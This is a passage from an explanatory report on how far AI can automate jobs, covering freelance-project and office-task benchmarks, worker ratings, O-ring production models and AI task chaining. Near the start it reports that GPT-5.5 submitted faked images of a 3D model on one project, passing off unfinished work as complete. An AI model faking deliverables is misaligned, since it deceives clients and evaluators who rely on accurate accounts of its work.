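| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The figures up to July come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Anthropic published the November figures in its announcement of Fable 5.2.

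Changes in how the models were run also contributed to the rise. For the July round, CAIS added a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Because Fable 5 cost more to run, it had a budget of up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average project's value, while the other models had $50.

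CAIS also tried and failed to replace the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overstated GPT-5.5's completion rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. At a completion rate of 41.3%, a client who hands over 100 projects gets about 41 acceptable results and still needs someone competent to identify them.

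OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers office and professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote assignments based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and produced a finished version of each. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's version with the human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI's version wins or ties. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 48%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

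At the end of 2025, the best AI matched professionals on most GDPval assignments but completed fewer than one in 20 projects on the Remote Labor Index. Much of GDPval consists of documents, which language models handle well, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require specialised design software. GDPval also compares AI's work with a professional's, while the Remote Labor Index judges whether a client would accept it. AI's work can tie with human work that a client would have rejected, or lose to excellent human work and still be good enough to use. Neither figure can be taken as AI's completion rate on work in general.

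### MIT's worker ratings

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, tested a much wider range of work. The researchers took tasks from the O*NET database and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a person's time. They wrote two realistic examples of each task and gave them to more than 40 models. People who had done the job then rated each answer from 1 (someone would have to redo it from scratch) to 9 (superior quality). An answer counted as a success at 7 or above, which meant a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits.

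Success rates depend heavily on where the bar for success is set. Mertens and colleagues fitted curves in March 2026 that pool old and new models, and those curves imply the following success rates.

| Time a person needs | Minimally sufficient | At least average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 10 hours | 56% | 45% | 23% |

Task length makes much less difference. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports that in the newest results, which draw on more than 60,000 ratings of over 6,000 tasks, success falls by only six or seven percentage points when a task is ten times as long. On METR's tasks, the estimates for Opus 4.6 imply that the same increase in length cuts success from 50% to 23%. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because a small improvement in AI takes tasks of a certain length from almost certain failure to almost certain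 success. They call their own flatter pattern a rising tide, in which AI improves at short and long tasks together. CAIS also found that projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR chooses long tasks whose steps depend on each other, so an early mistake can ruin the result. Many long office tasks may instead consist of parts that can go wrong separately. The slope also varies between kinds of work. In about a quarter of the occupational groups in the March results, success fell clearly as tasks got longer, by 6 to 23 points for a tenfold increase in length. In the other groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero.

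With a curve this flat, a time horizon exaggerates small changes. A gain of seven or eight points in the success rate multiplies the 50% horizon by ten. Mertens and colleagues estimated that between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to 65%, while the 50% horizon grew from three or four hours to a week. A manager who gave AI the same half-day tasks throughout would have noticed a moderate improvement.

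A gradually rising average can also hide abrupt changes in single tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of METR's tasks and always failed at another third, which shows how much its success can vary between tasks of similar length. If AI goes from failing to succeeding at each task within months, but at a different date for each, the average over thousands of tasks will still climb smoothly. Mertens's argument that gradual improvement gives workers time to adapt is more convincing for a workforce spread over many tasks than for a person whose job depends on one or two.

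### The forecast for 2030 and the models of 2026

The MIT researchers found that AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They forecast that by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. In autumn 2025, the best models succeeded on just over 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If the failure rate of roughly 30% halves every two and a half years, it will fall to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in autumn 2030, but it will not drop below 1% until about 2038. The 2038 date is the relevant one for work such as payroll, where mistakes are expensive.

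Mertens and colleagues called their forecast an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, and they saw reasons to expect a slowdown. The newest models in the March analysis date from 2025, so later evidence has to come from other tests, which show no slowdown. On the Remote Labor Index, failures fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, a rate that halves them about every year and a half. METR's horizon has a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the 3.8 months that Mertens and colleagues found in their own data.

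These tests cover different work, and some of the gain on the freelance projects came from bigger budgets and better supporting software, which employers can also pay for. The forecast for 2030 now looks more like a cautious estimate than an upper bound, at least for tasks where the AI receives all the information it needs. It may not receive that information at work, and Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate.

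### From finished projects to a role

All four tests start after somebody has found the work. A freelance project enters the Remote Labor Index after the freelancer has won the client and obtained a usable brief. Suppose a designer spends 25 hours a week on projects and 15 finding clients, agreeing on briefs and making changes after delivery. An AI that completed every project perfectly would save 62.5% of the designer's working time. By the formula for uplift, the designer could produce about 2.7 times as much, but someone would still have to do the rest of the job.

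A role also requires someone to keep track of things over months. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours, because people who know a project well rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. It also does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. A bookkeeper, for example, has to remember in October why the firm disputed a supplier's invoice in March. The bookkeeper's year may look like 12 two-day tasks that current models could easily do, but passing 12 separate tests, each with complete instructions, would not show whether an AI can remember what happened months earlier.

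Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizon is far shorter on real work than METR's trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with an extrapolation of that trend. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

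The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is inferred from scores on other benchmarks and looks too high. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would imply an 80% horizon of about three hours. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil. Even so, three hours is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes. Epoch AI's trial on its own work also suggests a gap. Hong notes that the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees included the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

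Finally, whoever holds a role has to answer for mistakes after delivery. A test ends when the judge gives a score, but a client may discover a fault three months later and expect someone to explain it, fix it and perhaps pay for the damage. If an AI does 200 jobs a year and gets 95% of them right, ten are wrong, and the firm may not know which ten. It can keep a person to look for them, buy insurance, or find a supplier who accepts liability for the AI's work. With insurance or a liable supplier, the firm could eliminate the role even if the AI's completion rate never rose above 95%.

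## When one badly done task spoils the output: the O-ring model

An AI that gets each of ten tasks right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. If the tasks are separate invoices, the firm loses only the bad ones, but if they are steps in designing one bridge, a single mistake can make the other nine steps worthless. Exposure scores add up the tasks in every job as if they were separate invoices. Economists model jobs like designing the bridge by multiplying the qualities of the tasks.

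### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the idea after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other components worked. Leaving out capital, the model is

expected output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's performance. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product one time in 20, or someone who always takes 5% off its value.

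Small differences in skill become large differences in output. If ten workers each have a q of 0.99, the product keeps 90% of its maximum value on average. If each has a q of 0.9, it keeps 35%. Hiring more people doesn't help, because several less skilled workers can't match the quality of one skilled worker's work.

The value of doing one task better also depends on how well the other tasks are done. Raising one worker's q from 0.9 to 1 adds about 4% of the product's maximum value if the other nine workers are at 0.9, and about 9% if they are at 0.99. So when machines make most of a process more reliable, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Autor made this argument about automation in 2015, and *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage.

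### One worker, ten tasks and a fixed number of hours

In Kremer's model, different workers do the tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) puts all the tasks in one job, so automating one task gives the worker more time for the others. The worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. Because the tasks are alike, the worker does best by dividing the time equally, which gives each task a quality of q = a·h/n. The firm can rent a machine that does one task with quality θ at a cost of r.

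Before automation, output is qⁿ. Once machines do k of the tasks, the worker spends h/(n − k) hours on each of the others and does them with quality q·n/(n − k). Dividing the new output by the old gives

output after / output before = (θ/q)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k).

The term (θ/q)^k is the gain or loss from giving k tasks to a machine that is better or worse than the worker. The rest is the focus effect, the gain in quality from spending more time on fewer tasks. The results for a job with ten tasks are as follows.

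| Tasks done by machines | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Machine quality at which output equals the original | Machine quality at which the latest task was worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| 10 | none left | 1 | 10 |

Quality is measured as a multiple of the worker's original quality, and the last column ignores the machines' cost. Five machines that are half as good as the worker cut output to 1/32 of its original level, but the worker does the other five tasks twice as well, which multiplies output by 32 and returns it to that level.

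When only the tenth task remains, however, the worker spends the whole day on it and does it ten times as well as before, so a machine must also be ten times as good to avoid lowering output. A machine that only matched the worker's original quality would cut output by 90%. In general, a machine that takes over the last of n tasks must be n times as good as the worker originally was to avoid lowering output.

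### The wage and the cost of machines

An employer also compares costs. Suppose the worker's original output was worth $300 a day, the wage is $200 a day, and each machine costs $20 a day and matches the worker's original quality. With nine machines and the worker doing the tenth task, output is worth $3,000 a day. Automating the tenth task too would save $180 a day in costs but reduce the value of output by $2,700.

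However, the firm could make up the lost output by running more machines. Ten sets of ten machines would produce the same $3,000 but cost $2,000 a day, while the worker and nine machines cost $380. If the price of a machine fell to $2 a day, the ten sets would cost $200 and the worker with nine machines $218, so the machines alone would be cheaper.

Even then the firm would have a better option. A worker with six machines costs $212 and produces 39 times the original output. Machines alone win only when they make a unit of output more cheaply than every possible mix of worker and machines:

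n·r / (θ/q)ⁿ < (k·r + w) / (output ratio with k machines), for every k from 0 to n − 1,

where w is the wage. For the job with ten tasks, this gives the following thresholds.

| Daily cost of one machine, as a share of the wage | Machine quality needed for machines alone to be cheapest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times the worker's original quality |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 0.8 times |

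A fall in the price of AI can therefore end a job even if the AI doesn't improve. The calculation assumes that customers will accept ten outputs worth $300 each instead of one worth $3,000. That may be true of advertising copy, but a defendant can't combine ten mediocre legal defences into a good one. In such work, the threshold stays close to ten however cheap the AI becomes.

### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

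Each machine raises the value of the next one, because it increases the output that the next one multiplies. Suppose machines cost $1,500 a day each and match the worker's original quality. One machine adds $474 a day to the original $300 of output, so it isn't worth renting. Two add about $1,490 but cost $3,000. Six add about $11,400 and cost $9,000, so the firm should rent either six or none.

The firm can therefore switch to automation abruptly even though machines improve slowly. No number of machines pays for itself at 95% of the worker's original quality, but five do at 96%, so the firm goes from automating nothing to automating half the job in one step. This is what Gans and Goldfarb mean when they say that smoothly improving automation can require bundled adoption.

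A firm can adopt machines in a bundle without replacing the worker, who keeps five tasks in this example. Bundled adoption also depends on the machines being expensive. If they cost almost nothing, the firm adds them one at a time as quality passes each threshold. An AI subscription may cost little per task, so sudden adoption is more likely where connecting the AI to a firm's records and procedures is expensive.

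### How partial automation can raise wages

With ten manual tasks, 1% more working time raises output by about 10%, because every task gets slightly better. Once five of the tasks are automated, it raises output by only about 5%, so an extra hour of the worker's time is worth more than before only if automation more than doubles total output. That requires machines more than about 57% as good as the worker was. If they are 50% as good, output is unchanged and an extra hour is worth half as much. If they are 100% as good, output is 32 times as large and an extra hour is worth 16 times as much.

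Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Some workers may still lose. In Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2026), the effect on a worker's wage depends on how good they are at the tasks that remain. A lawyer whose main strength is document review has less to gain from extra time for strategy than a colleague who is good at strategy.

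The prospect of full automation also weakens the worker's position. Gans notes that it makes wages harder to predict, because the worker may contribute more than before while the firm's alternative to employing them improves.

### When quality has a ceiling

These results depend on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. That may be roughly right for a research idea or a negotiating strategy, but an invoice can't be improved once it is correct. Kremer's q has a maximum of 1, and adding that limit to Gans and Goldfarb's model changes the results considerably.

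Suppose a person gets each of ten tasks right 90% of the time, so 35% of the products are good. If a machine takes over one task, the person has a ninth more time for each of the others, just enough to raise the success rate on each from 90% to 100%. Further time adds nothing. If machines take over five tasks and are half as good as the person was, with a success rate of 45% on each, only about 2% of products are good. Without the 100% ceiling, output would have stayed the same. With it, the machines would need a success rate of 81% to keep the share of good products at 35%.

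A ceiling on quality thus delays partial automation but brings replacement forward. A person left with only the last task can do it perfectly, but not ten times as well as before, so a machine with a 98% success rate would reduce output by just 2%. If a perfect product is worth $2,000, the person costs $50 per product and the machine costs $5 per task, replacing the person saves $45 per product. When the machines succeed 97% of the time on each task, replacing the person reduces the product's expected value by $45.60, slightly more than the saving, so the firm keeps the person. At 98%, the loss is about $33, and the firm saves money by replacing the person.

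With five tasks left, the person can do them perfectly in five-ninths of the day and could use the rest to handle more products, 1.8 times as many in total. Extra time now increases the number of products instead of their quality, so employment depends on how much more customers buy, as it did for the consultancy that sold reports.

Workers may also keep some of the time AI saves for themselves. Those surveyed in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) spent part of it on leisure at work, which makes sense for someone with a fixed quota. If workers keep all the saved time, the focus effect disappears and each machine has to be as good as the person it replaces. The survey also found that one task accounted for about 70% of a typical user's time savings, so AI may often save time on one task without affecting most of the others.

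### Jobs with few tasks

If quality has no ceiling, jobs with more tasks are better protected. A machine needs to be only twice as good as the worker originally was to take over the last task in a two-task job, but 20 times as good in a job with 20 tasks.

Imas and the co-author add an argument about investment. Suppose a firm has 500 workers in a role, who cost $50 million a year in total, and automating one of their tasks costs $10 million. If people still do 20 equal tasks, automating one saves at most $2.5 million a year, and the investment takes at least four years to pay for itself. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole $50 million a year, and the firm recovers its money in about ten weeks. Firms will therefore try harder to automate jobs with few tasks left. Imas and the co-author worry more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants,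 who analyse data, advise clients and coordinate teams, even though exposure scores rank the consultants higher.

A reader's comment under the post argues that if work done elsewhere makes 19 of a job's 20 tasks automatable, a firm that had no reason to invest before can remove the whole job by automating just one more. Workers would become more and more valuable and then lose the job overnight. General-purpose AI makes this more plausible because its developers pay for abilities that thousands of employers can use. However, the last task is often last because it is the hardest, and a large reward for automating it doesn't make it possible. A job could stay one task away from replacement for a long time and then end abruptly.

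Counting the tasks in a job is also hard. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used surveys from the O*NET database and found that the median occupation has 19 tasks. The three largest take up about 31% of the work on average. The surveys record how often people do a task but not how long it takes, so the calculation assumes that every task takes equally long each time. A job can also look diverse in the database but depend on one activity. For example, O*NET could divide driving into several tasks, but a single self-driving system might take over all of them at once.

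Employers can also change which tasks belong to a job, so the focus effect protects the worker only if the employer leaves the remaining tasks together. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the effect of AI depends partly on how much it costs to separate the tasks it can do from the rest of the job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, examines the cost of dividing work between people, which arises because whoever takes over has to reconstruct what the last person did. Standardised interfaces for machines can make a job split abruptly. Keeping a job's tasks together may also protect a senior post while eliminating the junior post whose holder used to do the automated task.

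### When no essential task needs a person

Gans and Goldfarb study one job. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, asks how wages across an economy change when machines can do some parts of a complex task, and when they can do all of them. The parts complement each other, but within each part machines can substitute for people.

The research reports from the section on elasticity illustrate the difference. Each report needs data analysis and interviews, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Machines do the analysis in both versions of the economy. In the first version they can't interview, and in the second they interview 1% as productively as they analyse data. The table gives wages relative to their starting level and the share of income that goes to workers.

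| Machine capacity, relative to the whole workforce doing analysis | Only people can interview: wage | Workers' share | Machines can also interview: wage | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.3 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 99% | 3.3 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 3.3 | 9% |

At first people do both interviews and analysis, and machines compete with them on analysis. Once machines have taken over all the analysis, people do only interviews, and adding machines makes interviews scarcer relative to analysis and raises wages. If machines can't interview, output eventually stops growing because there are too few interviewers. If machines can interview, firms start using them for it when machine capacity reaches 10. Wages then stop rising, output keeps growing, and the workers' share falls towards zero.

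Until that point, the two economies have the same wages and income shares. Rising pay therefore shows that people are still the bottleneck, but not that they will remain so. Growiec also finds that when people can choose how much to work, employment rises under partial automation and falls under full automation. When machines are imperfect substitutes for people, wages keep rising after full automation, but more slowly than output.

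Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar "phase transition". As long as some tasks still need people, human labour multiplies the output of computers, and the value of that labour grows as fast as the economy. Once computers can do every task, human labour only adds to output, and an hour of work is worth only the computing it saves, however large the economy becomes. Autor asks whether anyone would miss people if they stopped working, which is close to asking what people still contribute.

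According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Gans and Goldfarb's results suggest that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. In Growiec's model, that is true only while at least one essential task needs a person. New tasks don't change this if machines can do them too.

Growiec's main example is photography. Kodak employed about 145,000 people at its peak, while Instagram had 15 when it started. The comparison is weak evidence for the model because Instagram didn't automate film manufacturing, which digital cameras had made unnecessary, and it relied on phones that other companies' workers had designed and built.

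### Do real jobs multiply?

The evidence for multiplication comes mostly from firms and countries, not from tasks within one job. Kremer noted that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, as one would expect if firms with excellent staff gain most from excellent secretaries. He also cited a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills, in which one New England worker did the work of nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China on the same equipment. Small differences in skill could produce such large gaps if they multiply, but Kremer acknowledged that each of these facts could have other causes.

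Some work clearly doesn't fit the O-ring model. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* models an economy that also has "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as useful as one excellent worker. In the podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin judged that Kremer's logic applies well to a single person, whose weaknesses can cancel out their strengths, but much less well to a whole economy. Given time, firms can choose other ways of producing the same thing, with different weak links.

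*Automation Enables Specialization* reports the most direct evidence for the focus effect, from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers. Cashiers normally scan the goods and take the payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over the payment. When the researchers had them only scan, they scanned over 10% faster. But the experiment measured speed and doesn't show that the qualities of scanning and payment multiply.

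AI's results on long tasks are a rough test of strict multiplication. If a task ten times as long consisted of ten independent parts that all had to succeed, a success rate of 50% would fall to 0.1%. Success rates fell far less on METR's tasks, and even less in the MIT worker ratings. Averaging over easy and hard tasks explains some of the difference, since an AI that always succeeds at easy tasks will succeed at long versions of them too. AI agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, and many office tasks have parts that can be mediocre without spoiling the rest.

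Nobody has yet fully tested Gans and Goldfarb's model on a real job. Gans lists the information such a test would need, including how workers divided their time before and after adopting AI, how the quality of the remaining tasks changed, and whether firms automated several tasks at once. Researchers can't get this information from payroll data, because a worker's title, hours and salary may stay the same while the tasks change.

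## Checking, chaining and learning: why neighbouring tasks are automated together

If an AI completes each step of a job with probability p, and its failures are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. At a success rate of 95% per step, it has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step the chance is 60.5%, and at 99.9% it is 95.1%. Raising the success rate per step by four percentage points can therefore turn an AI that nearly always fails at the whole job into one that usually succeeds.

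An AI is more likely to finish a long task if it can correct its own mistakes. If it succeeds at 95% of steps and notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 7.7% to 60.5%. However, it can repair only the mistakes it recognises. A programming error is easy to notice when it causes a crash, but a wrong guess about what the client wanted can go undetected through all 50 steps.

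A person can also catch the mistakes, but the firm must then decide how often the person should check. Suppose each check takes ten minutes and reveals any mistake made since the previous check, and the AI then repeats that stretch of work until it passes. Frequent checks take up more of the person's time, but with rare checks a single mistake spoils more work.

| Success rate per step | Chance of 50 correct steps | Cheapest number of checkpoints | Expected checking time |
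|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 3 | 71 minutes |
| 97% | 21.8% | 2 | 43 minutes |
| 99% | 60.5% | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 1 | 11 minutes |

Checking after every step would take more than eight hours in each case. As the AI becomes more reliable, the person saves time because the AI needs fewer attempts and the work needs fewer checkpoints.

### AI chains

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a model of automation on this trade-off. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist might do the first and last steps manually and ask an AI to do the three in between. Fetching and analysing the data are then automated, because nobody checks the results before the AI uses them. Drafting the report is augmented, because the data scientist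 checks the AI's draft. These three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps in which a person checks only the last output.

The worker repeats the request until the output is acceptable, so

expected human time for a chain = time to request and check the last output / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is the AI's success rate on one step. The AI's own running time costs nothing, as it would under a flat subscription.

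Demirer and colleagues illustrate the formula with three steps. If the times are in minutes, the figures are as follows.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one request and check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3. Using AI for step 1 would take 25/0.95 = 26.3 minutes of human time instead of 25, and using it for step 2 would take 11.7 minutes instead of 6. For step 3, it would take 4.4 minutes instead of 8. The total for this split is 35.4 minutes.

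If the AI does all three steps in a chain, it succeeds in about 26% of attempts (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9). But each attempt takes only four minutes to request and check, so the expected total is 4/0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. The AI therefore does step 2 even though the person is better at it. The saving depends on including step 1, which is slow for the person to do or check but which the AI rarely gets wrong. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would raise the total to 39.8 minutes.

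The example assumes that a four-minute look at the final output reveals a mistake in any of the three steps. If the worker had to trace the result back through the earlier steps, and this took more than about nine minutes per attempt, the full chain would take longer than the original 35.4 minutes. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining can still save time when longer chains take longer to check, if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own. This is plausible for software with good tests, but less so for a well-written report based on the wrong data.

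### The same steps in a different order

A hypothetical workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. By hand, each easy step takes eight minutes and each hard one takes six. The AI succeeds at easy steps 70% of the time, and each check takes six minutes. It succeeds at hard steps 30% of the time, and each check takes 3.5 minutes.

If easy and hard steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest and takes 28 minutes. Using AI for a single easy step would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes, slightly longer than doing it by hand, and a chain that includes a hard step fails too often to save time. If the two easy steps are adjacent, the AI can do both with one check. That takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2 minutes.

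A firm would use AI for half the steps in one order and for none in the other, but an exposure score would be the same for both because it counts steps regardless of sequence.

### Small improvements and large reorganisations

Better AI makes any given arrangement a little cheaper. Occasionally it also makes a different arrangement the cheapest, which gives the firm reason to change several steps together. Demirer and colleagues show this with a hard step that takes six minutes by hand, followed by an easy one that takes eight. As the AI improves, its success rate rises on both steps but stays close to zero on the hard one for a long time.

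| Success on easy step | Success on hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost 0% | Person does both | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 2% | Person does the hard step and checks the easy one | 11.7 minutes |
| 90% | 31% | Person does the hard step and checks the easy one | 10.4 minutes |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both, person checks the end | 7.4 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both, person checks the end | 4.5 minutes |

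Improving the AI saves no time until its success rate on the easy step reaches 50%, because nobody uses it before then. Between 50% and about 92%, each further improvement saves less time than the one before. Above that, the chain takes the least time, and the person stops doing the hard step. Each improvement then saves much more time, because it makes both steps in the chain more reliable. Going from 70% to 90% on the easy step saves 1.3 minutes, while going from 95% to 99% saves 2.9 minutes.

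Human time is about 10.3 minutes both just before and just after the switch, so a record of hours worked would show nothing unusual on the day the person's job changed from doing the work to checking it. The alternating workflow is a more extreme example. If the AI's success rate on hard steps rises from 30% to 36%, the arrangement that takes the least human time changes from no AI to two chains that cover all four steps, but human time falls only from 28 minutes to 27.8.

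In the model, someone always checks the end of a chain, so the AI never replaces the last person. Even a perfect AI would leave four minutes of checking in the two-step example. But a firm might drop that check if failures would cost it less than checking does (see the section on end-to-end completion). Suppose a check costs $4 of the worker's time and a bad output costs the firm $300. If the chain fails 2% of the time, dropping the check costs $6 per output on average, so the firm keeps it. At a 1% failure rate, dropping it costs only $3, so the firm saves money by letting the AI work alone.

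A role can also end while people still do part of its work, because chains change the skills a job requires. In the long-run version of the model, a firm pays a worker for every skill the job needs, for the whole time the job takes. Dividing the job among specialists saves on wages but adds time whenever one worker hands over to another. Suppose a job consists of three tasks that take one, two and two hours and need skills worth $30, $10 and $20 an hour. Handing over takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The cheapest arrangement is to give the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another, which costs $180, compared with $185 for three specialists.

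Now suppose AI does the first task and the worker spends the hour checking it, which takes only a $10 skill. Three specialists then cost $105, while the old arrangement costs $110, so the firm splits the combined role, although people still work on all three tasks. With other numbers, AI would make broader jobs cheaper. Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about which effect will be larger.

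### Does the use of AI cluster?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model. They used the O*NET database's task lists for 872 occupations, the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and data in which Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. They counted a task as AI-executed if enough of these conversations covered it, and 13% of tasks qualified. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to order each occupation's tasks.

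They also used 525 groups of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members document the steps in the order people carry them out. These processes have no AI ratings, so they gave each step the ratings of the most similar O*NET task, if the two were similar enough. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and as a result just 4% of the documented steps counted as AI-executed.

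If firms use chains, AI-executed steps should come in unbroken runs. Runs averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the documented processes. Both averages were higher than in almost all of 1,000 random reorderings, where the average for the documented processes was 1.09. The clustering is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but most runs were only one step long.

The model also predicts that people are more likely to use AI for a task if they also use it for neighbouring tasks. To test this, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks across occupations, using 10,708 tasks in all. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be executed by AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. Adjusting for the type of occupation or activity reduced the difference to four to six points, which is still substantial given that AI executed 13% of tasks overall. With that adjustment,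 AI use two tasks away made no detectable difference.

Finally, workflows with scattered exposed steps should use less AI than workflows with the same number of exposed steps side by side. In the documented processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps executed by AI. The occupations showed no clear relationship. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where someone has recorded the true order of the steps. That may be right, but the estimate for the documented processes is fragile. It ranged from about −0.1 to −0.6 as they varied how closely a step had to match an O*NET task to be given that task's ratings.

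The inferred orders are a weakness too. When GPT-5-mini had to reconstruct 345 documented sequences from shuffled lists, it put 70% of neighbouring steps in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and got the entire sequence right in 24% of cases. Its answers to differently worded requests agreed with each other more than with the documents, so rewording the request doesn't remove its errors. If a language model tends to put similar tasks next to each other, its ordering alone could create clusters of AI use, whereas random errors would only blur the results. The documented processes rule this out as the only explanation for the longer runs, but not for the effect of neighbouring tasks, because too few of their steps were suitable for that test.

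A larger gap is that none of the data show anyone passing AI output to the next step unchecked. Two neighbouring tasks count as a run even if different people at different companies asked Claude about them. Neighbouring tasks also tend to resemble each other, which would produce some clustering even if chaining them never reduced the need for checks. The test results are consistent with firms using chains but don't establish that they do, and chatbot conversations from 2025 are weak evidence of how long current agents' chains are.

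### When doing one task teaches another

Automating only part of a job can save little even when the AI's work needs little checking. Trammell (2026) argues in *Workflows and Automation* that employers bundle tasks into jobs partly because doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. If AI takes over the first few tasks in such a group, workers may keep doing them anyway to stay good at the rest.

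In a post on Marginal Revolution, *The import of cross-task productivity*, Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. AI can write the code, but the programmer is slower at debugging code that someone else wrote. The savings over an eight-hour day would be as follows.

| Speed at debugging the AI's code, compared with one's own | Human time once AI can write code | Hours saved by automating coding | Further hours saved by automating debugging |
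|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 | 5 |
| 67% | 6 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 50% or less | 8 hours | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the programmer gains nothing from an AI that can do half the job and may sensibly ignore it, so measures of both uplift and adoption would suggest that the technology is useless. Once the AI can also debug, all eight hours of human work become unnecessary. A separate test of whether the AI can write the code alone would have shown that half the job was already automatable.

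This mechanism works against the focus effect, in which a worker improves at the remaining tasks by spending more time on them. Which is stronger probably varies between jobs. In the supermarket experiment, cashiers who only scanned goods got faster at it, and *Automation Enables Specialization* attributes none of the gain to learning. Taking payments probably teaches a cashier little about scanning, whereas programmers learn where the bugs are likely to be by writing the program themselves.

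Trammell cites an experiment from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* as evidence. In it, 52 developers learned a programming library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a test of skills that included reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time.

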